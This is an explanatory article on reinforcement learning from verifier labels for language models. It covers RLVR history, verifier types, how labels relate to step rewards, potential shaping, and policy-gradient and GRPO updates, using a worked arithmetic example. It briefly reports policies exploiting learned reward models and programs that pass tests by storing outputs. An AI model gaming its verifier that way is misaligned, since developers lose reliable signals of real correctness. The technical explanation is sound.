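# Reinforcement learning from verifier labels on language-model outputs, and how the labels relate to trajectory rewards

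## What is a verifier label, and what does it label?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a machine can check. The model writes several complete responses to the same question. A verifier, which is a program or a second model, checks each response and gives it a number called the verifier label, usually 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then makes the responses with high labels more likely. Each response gets only one label, even if it is tens of thousands of tokens (words and word fragments) long.

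Developers apply RLVR after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides later training into instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, where it learns from judgements that one output is better than another; and RLVR, the newest of the three.

### Where the practice came from

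*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) introduced the name RLVR for the last stage of an openly published training recipe. RLVR keeps the standard procedure for training on human preferences but replaces the learned scoring model with a checking function. About half of the 29,946 prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a program can test. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

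Lambert recalls that the team first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fits arithmetic, where a problem has one true answer, but it fits programming poorly, because many different programs can be correct and pass the same test. Lambert traces the idea, which is older than either name, to STaR and TRICE, methods from 2022 and 2023 that used known answers to encourage good reasoning, and to VinePPO, which already trained on right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics.

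The scale changed in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) in January, and *Nature* published a version in September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The *Nature* version describes R1-Zero, a model trained with rule-based labels and no worked solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies on verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers*. They credit DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the approach, which they report now underpins most open reasoning models.

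By October 2026, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) had called training on automatically checkable outcomes the dominant recipe for post-training. Makers of the most advanced closed models publish few details, so the evidence comes mainly from open ones. Several open models now use reinforcement learning even more heavily than R1 did. Lambert describes recipes in which developers use extensive reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each field, then merge the specialists' skills into one model. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

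### A response as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step, which Lambert illustrates with a thermostat. At each reading, the room is in some state, say 65°F, and the thermostat takes an action by switching the heater on or off. The room then warms or cools, which is the transition to the next state. The thermostat receives a *step reward* of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The *trajectory reward* is the sum of all the step rewards, so it is 6 if the room is in range at six readings out of ten.

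Text generation fits the same scheme. *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the action as the choice of the next token and the state as essentially the prompt plus the tokens so far. The transition appends the chosen token, and it is deterministic because the same text followed by the same token always gives the same new text. In agent tasks, however, when a model searches the web or runs code, the tool's reply also joins the sequence, and the model does not choose what the reply contains.

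The example from here on is the prompt *What is 27 × 14 − 50?*, whose correct answer is 328. Suppose a language model samples eight responses to it, and a program compares each final answer with 328.

| Response | Working | Final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 × 14 = 378; 378 − 50 = 328 | 328 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 × 14 = 368; 368 − 50 = 318 | 318 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 × 14 = 378; 378 − 50 = 338 | 338 | 0 |
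| 4 | 27 × 4 = 108; 27 × 1 = 27; 108 + 27 = 135; 135 − 50 = 85 | 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 27 × 14 = 388; 388 − 50 = 338 | 338 | 0 |
| 6 | 27 × 10 = 270; 27 × 4 = 108; 270 + 108 = 378; 378 − 50 = 328 | 328 | 1 |
| 7 | 14 − 50 = −36; 27 × (−36) = −972 | −972 | 0 |
| 8 | 27 × 14 = 378 | 378 | 0 |

Eight is a realistic number of responses to sample per problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight in the mathematics experiments of *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, and Guo and colleagues sampled sixteen.

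The *policy* is the language model, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. After "378 − 50 =", it might assign 70% to "328" (treating the number as one token), 10% to "338", and spread the remaining 20% over all other tokens. Appending a token is deterministic, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

A *trajectory* is the prompt followed by all the tokens of one response, so each row of the table is a shortened trajectory. The *horizon*, H, is the maximum number of tokens or steps in a trajectory. A horizon of a hundred tokens would be enough for these examples, but Guo and colleagues allowed R1-Zero 32,768 tokens per response for most of its training and 65,536 after that.

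The *advantage* of an action or a response is how much better it does than the policy's average from the same starting point. The eight labels average 0.25, so the estimated advantage is 0.75 for Response 1 and −0.25 for Response 2. A single token can also have an advantage. If the policy reaches the right answer 70% of the time after writing "378 − 50 =", then choosing "328" at that point has an advantage of 0.3, and choosing "338" has an advantage of −0.7.

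*Outcome supervision* gives one number for the whole trajectory, while *process supervision* gives a number for every step. The labels in the table are outcome supervision, so Response 3, which multiplied correctly but made a mistake in the final subtraction, gets 0, the same as Response 7, which got the order of operations wrong from the start. Under process supervision, Response 3 might get 1 for its multiplication and 0 for its subtraction. People who label steps often use three values. In the scheme Lambert describes, they mark each step as correct (1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1), regardless of whether the solution is heading for the right answer.

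Lambert notes that practitioners often treat the complete response as a single action, with one reward and a horizon of one, rather than as a sequence of steps. Both descriptions can fit the same training run, and they differ only in what, if anything, a label implies about the tokens inside the response.

### What verifiers compare, and what they return

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what each one compares a response with, and arrive at answer checkers, execution-based checkers and judging models.

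An answer checker suits tasks with a known result. It extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form, and compares it with a reference answer by matching characters, allowing a numerical tolerance or doing symbolic algebra. Developers make extraction easier by having the model write its answer in a marked place. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The response works through the additions and ends with 77 in a box. A short search pattern extracts the 77, and the checker returns 1. The comparison is harder than it looks because the checker has to recognise equal values in different notation. If the reference is 8/5, for example, 1.6 should count as well (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*).

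Some programs check a response without a reference answer. For the instruction-following prompts in Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used a function for each type of constraint to test whether the response satisfied the constraint.

Execution-based checkers run the response. For a prompt that asks for a function to compute Fibonacci numbers, Lambert's unit tests call the function on 0, 1 and 10 and check that it returns 0, 1 and 55. The label is 1 if every test passes. Because the label depends only on these outputs, a program that merely stored the three results would get the same label as a real solution, which is one reason developers write many tests.

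Proof checkers belong to this family. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, while tools such as Dafny try to prove that a program meets a written specification. Both compare the response with a formal statement. Gupta and Joshi observe that Lean can certify that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

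Zhou and colleagues mention chemistry, healthcare, law and economics as fields where rule-based checking is hard to apply. In these fields, a language model reads the response, usually alongside a reference answer, and returns a verdict or a score. Some teams prompt a general-purpose model to do this, and others train a specialized one. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends treating any learned verifier's score as an approximation of correctness. A model that grades individual steps in the same way is called a process reward model.

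Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training and because retraining the models takes a lot of computation. They did use them for general requests, which no rule can grade. They trained one of these, a safety model, on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

Verifier labels can take values other than 0 and 1. Lambert and colleagues gave 10 to a correct response and −10 to any response that hit the length limit before it ended. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines a verifiable reward as a whole number from 0 to a maximum K. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), code that builds but fails Dafny's verification still earns partial credit. When labels are only 0 or 1, their average is the share of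 responses that the verifier accepts. Partial credit makes the average harder to interpret, because it can rise during training while the share of fully verified programs stays the same.

A label can also be the sum of several rewards. Guo and colleagues added a reward for the right answer to a reward for putting the reasoning inside the required tags, with equal weight. When they trained R1 itself, they also added the share of words in the intended language. Such a total is a sum over criteria, each applied to the response as a whole, whereas a trajectory reward is a sum over steps.

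The verifier label is also distinct from the *intended reward*, the trajectory reward that the designer wants. A ninth response to the arithmetic prompt might read "27 × 14 = 388; 388 − 50 = 328". Its two mistakes cancel, so the checker returns 1. That label is accurate if the designer wants correct final answers, but if the designer wants sound arithmetic, it is a false positive, a wrong response that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi point out that, for reasoning in general, taking final-answer correctness as the intended reward is already a choice. The opposite error is a false negative, a right response that the verifier rejects, such as "328.0" when the checker only matches characters.

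### One round of training

A round begins with the policy generating eight responses to the arithmetic prompt. The responses differ because the policy samples each token at random according to its probabilities. The answer checker then compares each final answer with 328 and returns 1 for Responses 1 and 6, which match, and 0 for the other six.

Finally, a training algorithm makes a small change to the model's parameters. The algorithm is most often GRPO, which compares each response's label with those of the other responses to the same prompt. *ReSyn* (2026) describes this step as making solutions with a positive reward more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Nobody ever shows the model a correct solution. The policy itself generated responses 1 and 6, and training adds only the information that these two passed.

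One such change has little effect, so the cycle repeats with other prompts and returns to earlier ones. Lambert notes that RLVR can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas instruction tuning usually makes one or two passes. Other runs use a large supply of problems instead. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. This produced about 5.3 million labels in only 1.6 passes over the questions.

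In the arithmetic example, the checker used only the final answer, so deleting the working would not have changed any of the eight labels. But the update acts on the whole response. Making Response 6 more likely also reinforces its step of splitting 14 into 10 and 4, which may well have helped, and any irrelevant phrases it contains. The update reinforces the correct line "27 × 14 = 378" in Response 1 but penalises the same line in Responses 3 and 8.

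This mismatch is greater in long agent trajectories. A model may call a dozen tools before it answers, but most RLVR methods for tool use still reward only the outcome, according to *Guided by Trajectories* (2026). A useful search early in a failed attempt then gets the same label as the mistake that caused the failure.

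## In what sense is the label a sum of rewards along the response?

A verifier label is one number for a whole response, while the trajectory reward is a sum over steps. Giving the last token a reward equal to the label and every other token a reward of 0 always makes the two equal. This works for any label because, in text generation, the state contains everything written so far, so the last token's reward can depend on the entire response. The claim that a label is a sum therefore means little without restrictions on the step rewards, such as requiring each one to measure whether that step is correct. Researchers have chosen different restrictions, and the same response can get quite different totals under them.

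### One reward at the end, or one action

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a token-wise and a trajectory-wise view of training a language model. In the token-wise view, each token is an action and the reward arrives only at the end. The checker accepted Response 1 to the arithmetic prompt, so in this view its last token has a reward of 1 and every earlier token has a reward of 0.

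The trajectory-wise view treats the complete response as a single action. This makes the task a *contextual bandit*, in which the prompt is the context and each response receives one reward. There are no intermediate states, so the sum has one term. Both views give Response 1 a total of 1, and no collection of labels could show that one view is right and the other wrong.

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the main appeal of the bandit view is that the model has no environment to explore, since appending a token always has the same effect. This appeal is weaker when the model uses tools, because it does not choose the tools' replies and so cannot select a complete trajectory as one action.

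A single training run often combines the two views. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call it a contradiction that standard training on human feedback learns a reward for whole responses, as in a bandit, and then runs an algorithm that estimates values and makes updates token by token. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) places direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, in the bandit setting. According to the paper, researchers can rewrite DPO token by token in theory, but this version is hard to train in practice because the data contain only one judgement per sequence.

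Rafailov and colleagues also write out the token-by-token algorithm's reward, which is not zero before the last token. Besides the score for the response, the algorithm receives β × log π_ref for each token, where π_ref is the probability that a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training, gives to that token, and β is a small constant. It also receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied. On average, these two terms amount to a penalty of β × log(π/π_ref) per token, where π is the current policy's probability. If β is 0.1 and training has tripled a token's probability, the penalty for that token is about 0.11. The run therefore maximises the label, which arrives all at once, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which accumulates along the response.

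### A sum that also measures speed

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) uses step rewards that can be nonzero before the last token. Its *bi-level reward* is 0 at every token until the response first reaches the correct solution, then 1 at that token and every later token up to the horizon, whatever the model writes next. With a horizon of 10 and a first success at token 4, the reward is 1 at tokens 4 to 10, so the trajectory reward is 7. A first success at token 9 gives 2, and a response that never succeeds gets 0.

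The total thus measures speed as well as correctness, so a policy that solves fewer problems can have a higher average total. For example, a policy that solves half of all problems at the first token and fails on the rest averages 0.5 × 10 = 5. A policy that solves 80% of the problems, always at token 6, averages 0.8 × 5 = 4. The first policy therefore scores higher under the bi-level reward, even though the second would score higher under a 0/1 label, with an average of 0.8 against 0.5.

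The bi-level reward and an answer checker can also give different results for the same response. Suppose a model writes "378 − 50 = 328" and then changes its answer to 338. The model keeps receiving rewards of 1 because it has already reached the correct solution, but a checker that checks only the final answer returns 0.

Setlur and colleagues are inconsistent about what their verifier predicts. In prose, they describe a verifier trained to predict "sparse 0/1 correctness", but the first step of their Algorithm 1 annotates each response with the bi-level reward. Their experiments use both. In a toy task, the prompt is five numbers, a hidden rule maps each number to a token, and a response succeeds once the five matching tokens appear in a row. The verifier for this task predicts a whole number from 0 to H, although a response can total at most H − 4 because it cannot succeed before its fifth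 token. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, they train the verifier on 0/1 labels obtained by matching final answers.

Setlur and colleagues' theorems compare learning from labels with imitating an expert, and a gain in the bi-level total could come entirely from solving the same problems faster. They address this objection by comparing each method with the best policy within a fixed distance of the starting model. They argue that as the token budget grows, this policy can only keep improving by solving new problems, so a method that stays close to it must be solving harder problems too. The argument is plausible, but it applies to large budgets, and a bi-level total still can't be read as a success rate at any particular budget.

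Few developers train on the bi-level reward itself. Setlur and colleagues offer it as a formal model of length penalties and of training schedules that push models towards shorter solutions. It matches a simple length penalty exactly for some responses and poorly for others. Suppose a correct response receives 1, each token subtracts 1/(H + 1), and the response stops as soon as it is correct. With H = 10 and success at token 4, the result is 1 − 4/11 = 7/11, which is the bi-level total of 7 divided by 11. For every correct response, the result is likewise the bi-level total divided by H + 1.

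The two rewards no longer match for wrong responses. The bi-level reward gives all of them 0, but the length penalty gives a one-token wrong answer −1/11 and a ten-token wrong answer −10/11. Giving up after one token then has a higher expected reward than a ten-token attempt unless the attempt has more than a 9/11 chance of success. Under the bi-level reward, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Applying the length penalty only to correct responses would remove this difference.

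Other penalties do not accumulate from token to token. Lambert and colleagues gave a single penalty of −10 to responses that reached the length limit, which fits the model in which the last token receives the whole reward.

### Labels that are right on average

In another group of models, each step has a reward and the label is a measurement of their sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies an agent that sees the states it visited and the actions it took, but learns only the total of its step rewards at the end of each episode. Each step reward is random and lies between 0 and 1. In one example, a self-driving car, a person would have to score every action in every situation to provide step rewards, which Efroni and colleagues call a Sisyphean task. Scoring a whole drive would be easier.

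Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, assume less. They require only that the label lie between 0 and H and that its average over repeated gradings of the same trajectory equal the trajectory reward. The label need not be the total of anything that happened during the episode.

Under this condition, a label with only two values can represent a graded sum. If a response has four steps, three of them right, and each right step earns 1, the trajectory reward is 3. A label that is 4 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise has mean 4 × 3/4 + 0 × 1/4 = 3, so it is unbiased even though it never equals 3. More generally, for any sum R between 0 and H, a label that is H with probability R/H and 0 otherwise is unbiased. Dividing this label by H gives an ordinary 0/1 label whose mean is the average step reward.

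This two-valued label is noisy. Its variance is R(H − R), which can be as large as H²/4. In the model of Efroni and colleagues, the noise comes from H independent step rewards, so the variance is at most H/4. For a thousand steps, the standard deviation can reach 500 with the two-valued label but only about 16 with the sum of noisy steps. Ren and Xie prove that replacing step rewards with one unbiased label raises the number of trajectories a learner needs.

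An answer checker usually does not fit this description, because it is deterministic. It gives the same response the same label every time, so the mean label is that label, and it can equal the trajectory reward only if the reward is 0 or 1. Response 3 contains a correct multiplication followed by a wrong subtraction. If the designer intends one point for each correct step, its trajectory reward is 1 out of 2, and an unbiased verifier would accept it half of the time, but the answer checker always rejects it. A judging model that samples a new verdict on each call is random, as the description requires, but its verdicts can still be wrong on average. If a judge accepts one in five responses that meet none of the requirements, its mean score for such responses is 0.2 when the intended reward is 0.

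### When success is not a sum

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the label measures a sum of step rewards. Its example is a robot folding clothes. Scoring each movement of the arm is hard, but a person can see at the end whether the clothes are folded. The learner receives a 0 or a 1 after each episode and tries to collect as many 1s as possible.

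They describe each trajectory by a list of features, such as which action the agent took in which state. They multiply each feature by an unknown weight and add the results to get a score z. The label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function, which is near 0 for very negative scores, one half at z = 0, and near 1 for very positive scores. Even when the score is a sum over steps, the probability of success is not, because the logistic function is nonlinear.

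The table compares three models for a response with four steps. For the logistic model, suppose the score is twice the number of correct steps, minus 5. The last column is the product of the step rewards, which is 1 only if every step is correct.

| Right steps out of four | Unbiased two-valued label: chance of 4 | Logistic label: chance of 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 95% | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 73% | 0 |
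| 2 | 50% | 27% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 5% | 0 |
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 0 |

Each additional correct step adds 25 percentage points in the unbiased model, but in the logistic model the first adds only 4 and the third adds 46. A step therefore has no fixed value in the logistic model, because its effect depends on the rest of the trajectory.

The best next action can therefore depend on the past. Suppose one step remains, and an agent can either stop or make a risky tool call that raises or lowers its score by 3 with equal probability. With a score of 3, stopping succeeds 95% of the time and the call 75%. With a score of −3, stopping succeeds 5% of the time and the call 25%. An agent that sees only its current surroundings, with no record of earlier steps, cannot tell which score it has, so Chatterji and colleagues allow policies that depend on the whole history. This extension is unnecessary for a language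 model because its state is already the whole history.

Ren and Xie consider the product in the last column, which they call the *all-success* outcome, as a case in which the recorded outcome is the objective itself. A proof in Lean comes close to this model, since the checker rejects the whole proof if any step is invalid. An arithmetic answer checker fits less well. The ninth response to the arithmetic prompt contains two mistakes that cancel, so the checker returns 1 even though the sum and the product of the step scores are both 0.

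The product can still be written as a sum if step rewards may depend on earlier steps. Suppose the reward is −1 at the first failure and 0 everywhere else. The total is then 0 if every step succeeds and −1 otherwise, which is the product minus 1. Each reward can be computed from the prefix. But a step's reward no longer describes that step alone, because a mistake gets −1 if it is the first and 0 otherwise.

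Partial credit replaces a product with an average, usually over requirements rather than steps. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) turn each instruction into a checklist and have a language model judge every item. In one of their examples, the response must consist of exactly three bullet points, name Paris, and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements has a strict score of 0 and a partial score of 2/3. They call the difference the *relaxation gap* and treat strict success as the real target. The gap grows with the length of the checklist. A response that meets nine of ten requirements has a partial score of 0.9, but its strict score is still 0.

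Dash and colleagues compare their checklists to unit tests, and the share of tests that a program passes is likewise a sum over tests divided by their number. Only some of the terms in these sums correspond to a place in the response. If a response uses the forbidden word "travel", the penalty can be put on the token that broke the rule. But a requirement of exactly three bullet points can be checked only when the response ends, and half a program may fail every test that the finished program passes.

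### What labels reveal about single steps

Suppose the label is the sum of some step rewards, without noise, and someone has labelled every possible response to a prompt. Efroni and colleagues remark that, in general, one cannot recover an episode's step rewards from their sum. For a language model, we can say exactly what the labels leave unknown about the reward of each token.

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, each prefix is a node, and each token leads from one prefix to a longer one. Let r and r′ be two assignments of rewards to tokens, without discounting, that give the same total on every complete response. For each prefix s, let Φ(s) be the sum of the differences r′ − r over the tokens between the prompt and s. Only one path leads from the prompt to s, so Φ(s) is a single number. Appending a token a to s gives a longer prefix s′ and adds one more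 difference:

Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + r′(s, a) − r(s, a).

Moving the terms around gives

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ is 0 at the prompt, because there is nothing to add yet, and at every complete response, because r and r′ have equal totals there. The two assignments therefore differ only by the change in Φ, which is defined on prefixes. This modification is known as *potential shaping*, and Φ is the potential.

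Conversely, if Φ is 0 at the prompt and at all complete responses, adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each token leaves the total for every response unchanged, because each intermediate value of Φ is added once and subtracted once. The labels therefore determine the total reward for each response but not how it is divided among the tokens. The argument also covers tool replies, provided that they become part of the prefix.

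The arithmetic prompt shows how much freedom this leaves. From the prefix ending in "378 − 50 =", the policy reaches the right answer 70% of the time. We can treat that prefix as one step and the final number as another.

| Value of Φ at the prefix | Reward for reaching the prefix | Reward for then writing 328 | Reward for then writing 338 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
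| −5 | −5 | 6 | 5 |

In every row, the total is 1 for the response that ends in 328 and 0 for the one that ends in 338. The middle row looks sensible, since it credits the correct multiplication and penalises the wrong subtraction by how much it lowered the success rate. The bottom row is absurd as an account of the arithmetic, because it penalises the correct multiplication and gives a mistake a reward of 5. Both rows fit the labels equally well, so any preference for the middle row has to rest on other information, such as the policy's success rate from that prefix.

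Counting unknowns and equations gives the same result. With a vocabulary of two tokens and responses of length two, the tree has six token choices, each with an unknown step reward, but only four complete responses, each giving one equation. That leaves two free numbers, which are the values of Φ at the two one-token prefixes. In general, there is one free number for every unfinished prefix other than the prompt.

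Efroni and colleagues estimate step rewards from totals by least squares, choosing the rewards whose sums come closest to the observed totals, with a small penalty on large rewards. In their setting, the same action in the same state can occur several times in one episode and again in others, in different combinations, and each combination supplies a new equation. In a language model's response, the state is the prefix, and no prefix occurs twice. If the method has only one labelled response of H tokens, the label doesn't determine how to divide the reward among them. The penalty then makes the method give every token the same reward, which is the label divided by the sum of H and the penalty's weight.

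If the label is a product of step rewards, even perfect labels give less information about the steps. When each step in a four-step response scores 1 for success or 0 for failure, 15 of the 16 possible patterns have a product of 0. A label of 0 could therefore mean anywhere from one to four failures, so it determines neither the individual step rewards nor their sum.

Choosing a policy doesn't require knowing how the label divides into step rewards. If two step-reward functions have the same total on every response, each policy has the same average total under both, so the ranking of policies is the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng et al., 1999) proved more generally that adding a difference of potentials to the reward preserves the optimal policy. Apart from rescaling the rewards, no other change is certain to preserve it without more knowledge of the environment.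 The division matters for identifying which step went wrong or for training on step rewards without waiting for complete responses.

### Discounted returns and comparisons

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same question in a more general setting. Its environments have finitely many states, and trajectories never end, though they can stay forever in a terminal state with zero reward. A reward received after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. Potential shaping here adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′.

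Their theorem on returns assumes access to the exact discounted total of every possible trajectory from every starting state. Those totals determine the step rewards up to potential shaping with Φ = 0 at the starting states. They don't constrain the reward on transitions that no trajectory can reach. The result for the tree of prefixes is similar, but shaping preserves the totals for a slightly different reason. With discounting, the discounted value of Φ at the last state approaches zero as the trajectory gets longer, whereas without discounting Φ has to be 0 at the end of each response.

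The difference matters because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, training on human feedback typically uses no discount. A discount would also change what the label measures. With γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 on the last token adds about 0.91 to the total for a 100-token response and 0.37 for a 1,000-token one, so the total would favour short correct responses over long ones, as the bi-level reward does.

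Skalse and colleagues extend the analysis to comparisons between trajectories. In their noisy model, the judge prefers the trajectory with the higher return more often, at a rate that depends on the difference in return. The judge might choose the better trajectory 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. With unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories, the learner can recover the step rewards up to potential shaping, as it can from returns. The one change is that Φ may now take any value at the starting states, as long as it is the same for all of them, because adding a constant to every return doesn't change any comparison.

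For language models, the constant can usually differ from prompt to prompt, because people normally compare two responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that rewards for whole responses produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Ren and Xie likewise observe that a uniform shift in returns cannot be identified from comparisons and is not needed for policy optimization.

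A judge who never makes mistakes provides less information. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the returns, so doubling every reward doesn't change them, and Skalse and colleagues leave open whether further ambiguities remain. When outcomes are random, the order may not be enough to find the best policy. For example, the choice between a guaranteed middling result and an even chance of a good or a bad one depends on how far apart the three returns are. If the judge can also compare such gambles, the only remaining ambiguities are potential shaping with the same potential at every initial state, rescaling by a positive factor, and the rewards of unreachable transitions.

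Errors help in this model because they follow a known formula, so the size of each difference can be inferred from how often they occur. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on that formula and on unlimited data, and that other kinds of noise may not help in the same way.

Of the comparisons they analyse, only noisy comparisons between trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible step. The judge can compare a one-step fragment with an empty one, whose return is 0. The step's reward then follows directly from how often the judge prefers the step.

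## How does a language model learn from one label per response?

A training algorithm only has to estimate how a small change in the model's parameters would change the average label. It can do this from a few labelled responses, without identifying which tokens led to each label.

### From labels to an update

For a fixed prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy generates response y, and let r(y) be the label that the verifier gives it. The average label is

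J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises J fastest. The parameters affect π but not the verifier, so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y). Nobody can list every possible response, but ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), which gives

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

The right-hand side is the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over responses that the policy generates. We can therefore estimate it by sampling, say, eight responses, multiplying the gradient of each one's log-probability by its label, and taking the mean. Researchers call this a *policy gradient*, and its simplest form is the algorithm REINFORCE.

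The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The label multiplies the whole sum, so every token in the response gets the same weight. In agent tasks, the tools' replies add terms to the sum, but Lambert shows that these terms have zero gradient because they do not depend on the model's parameters.

Even when every token has the same weight, training changes some tokens' scores more than others. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. Raising the log-probability of a chosen token increases its logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability. This factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.3 for one with a probability of 70%.

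Giving every token in a response the same weight can still separate good tokens from bad ones, because the average over many responses credits each token correctly even though no single update does. Suppose that after "378 − 50 =", the policy writes 328 with probability 0.7 and 338 with probability 0.1. When it writes 328, the label is 1, and the update raises the logit of 328 by 0.3 and lowers the logit of 338 by 0.1. When it writes anything else, the label is 0 and nothing changes. The average update is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for 328 and 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.07 for 338. These values equal each token's probability times its advantage, which is 0.7 × 0.3 for 328 and 0.1 × (−0.7) for 338.

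### Subtracting a baseline

In the scheme above, responses with a label of 0 have no effect. Most algorithms subtract a *baseline* b from every label, so that poor responses become less likely. The expected gradient stays the same. Subtracting b changes it by

b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇(Σ π(y)) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the parameters are. The same argument works token by token, so b may depend on the prefix, but not on the token that comes next.

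Subtracting a baseline from the label changes the variance of the gradient estimate. Suppose a single logit decides whether a response is right. At a success probability of 0.25, subtracting the average label, 0.25, lowers the variance of a one-sample estimate from 0.105 to 0.047. The average label is not always a good baseline, because at a success probability of 0.7, subtracting 0.7 raises the variance from 0.019 to 0.034. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the average label as a near-optimal baseline, but only by treating the label and the gradient as independent, which they are not in this example.

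Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the outcome from each prefix and uses that prediction as the baseline. The newer algorithms compute the baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the mean label of the other seven responses, which gives Response 1 an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.857 and Response 2 an advantage of 0 − 2/7 = −0.286. Subtracting the mean of all eight labels gives 0.75 and −0.25, which are the RLOO advantages multiplied by 7/8.

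### Unknown token rewards

A designer may have real rewards for individual tokens in mind but train only on their total. A theorem by He and colleagues shows that the labels alone are still enough to estimate the policy gradient for the token rewards without bias, whatever those rewards are. The theorem assumes that each label equals the sum of the response's token rewards, possibly discounted.

The proof uses the baseline argument. A token can affect only its own reward and later ones, so the textbook policy gradient multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by the sum of those rewards. Earlier rewards depend only on the prefix, so adding them to the sum acts like a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged. The multiplier for every token is then the sum of all the rewards, which equals the full label.

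We can check this with two of the earlier ways to divide the label for the arithmetic prompt. The sensible one gives 0.3 for writing 328 after "378 − 50 =" and −0.7 for any other number, so the average push on the logit of 328 is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.21. The absurd one gives 6 for 328 and 5 for any other number, so the average push is 0.7 × 6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 5 × (−0.7) = 0.21. The undivided label also gives 0.21.

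The theorem's main assumption fails when an answer checker supplies the labels but the designer wants to reward each correct step, such as the multiplication in Response 3. Training then follows the gradient of the label, and the theorem does not connect that gradient to the intended reward.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose a response has 1,000 steps, and each independently earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The standard deviation is 0.5 for one step's reward and about 16 for the total, so nearly all the variation in a step's weight comes from other steps. He et al. say that such algorithms have a "capability of token-level modeling", by which they mean that the gradient is unbiased. The algorithm still cannot identify from one response which token mattered.

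### GRPO and its revisions

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its DeepSeekMath paper. The algorithm does without PPO's second network and computes the advantage of response i from its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the labels) / (standard deviation of the labels).

Two of the eight responses to the arithmetic prompt are correct, so the mean label is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token in it, so it raises the probability of the line "27 × 14 = 378" with weight 1.73 in Response 1 and lowers it with weight 0.58 in Response 3.

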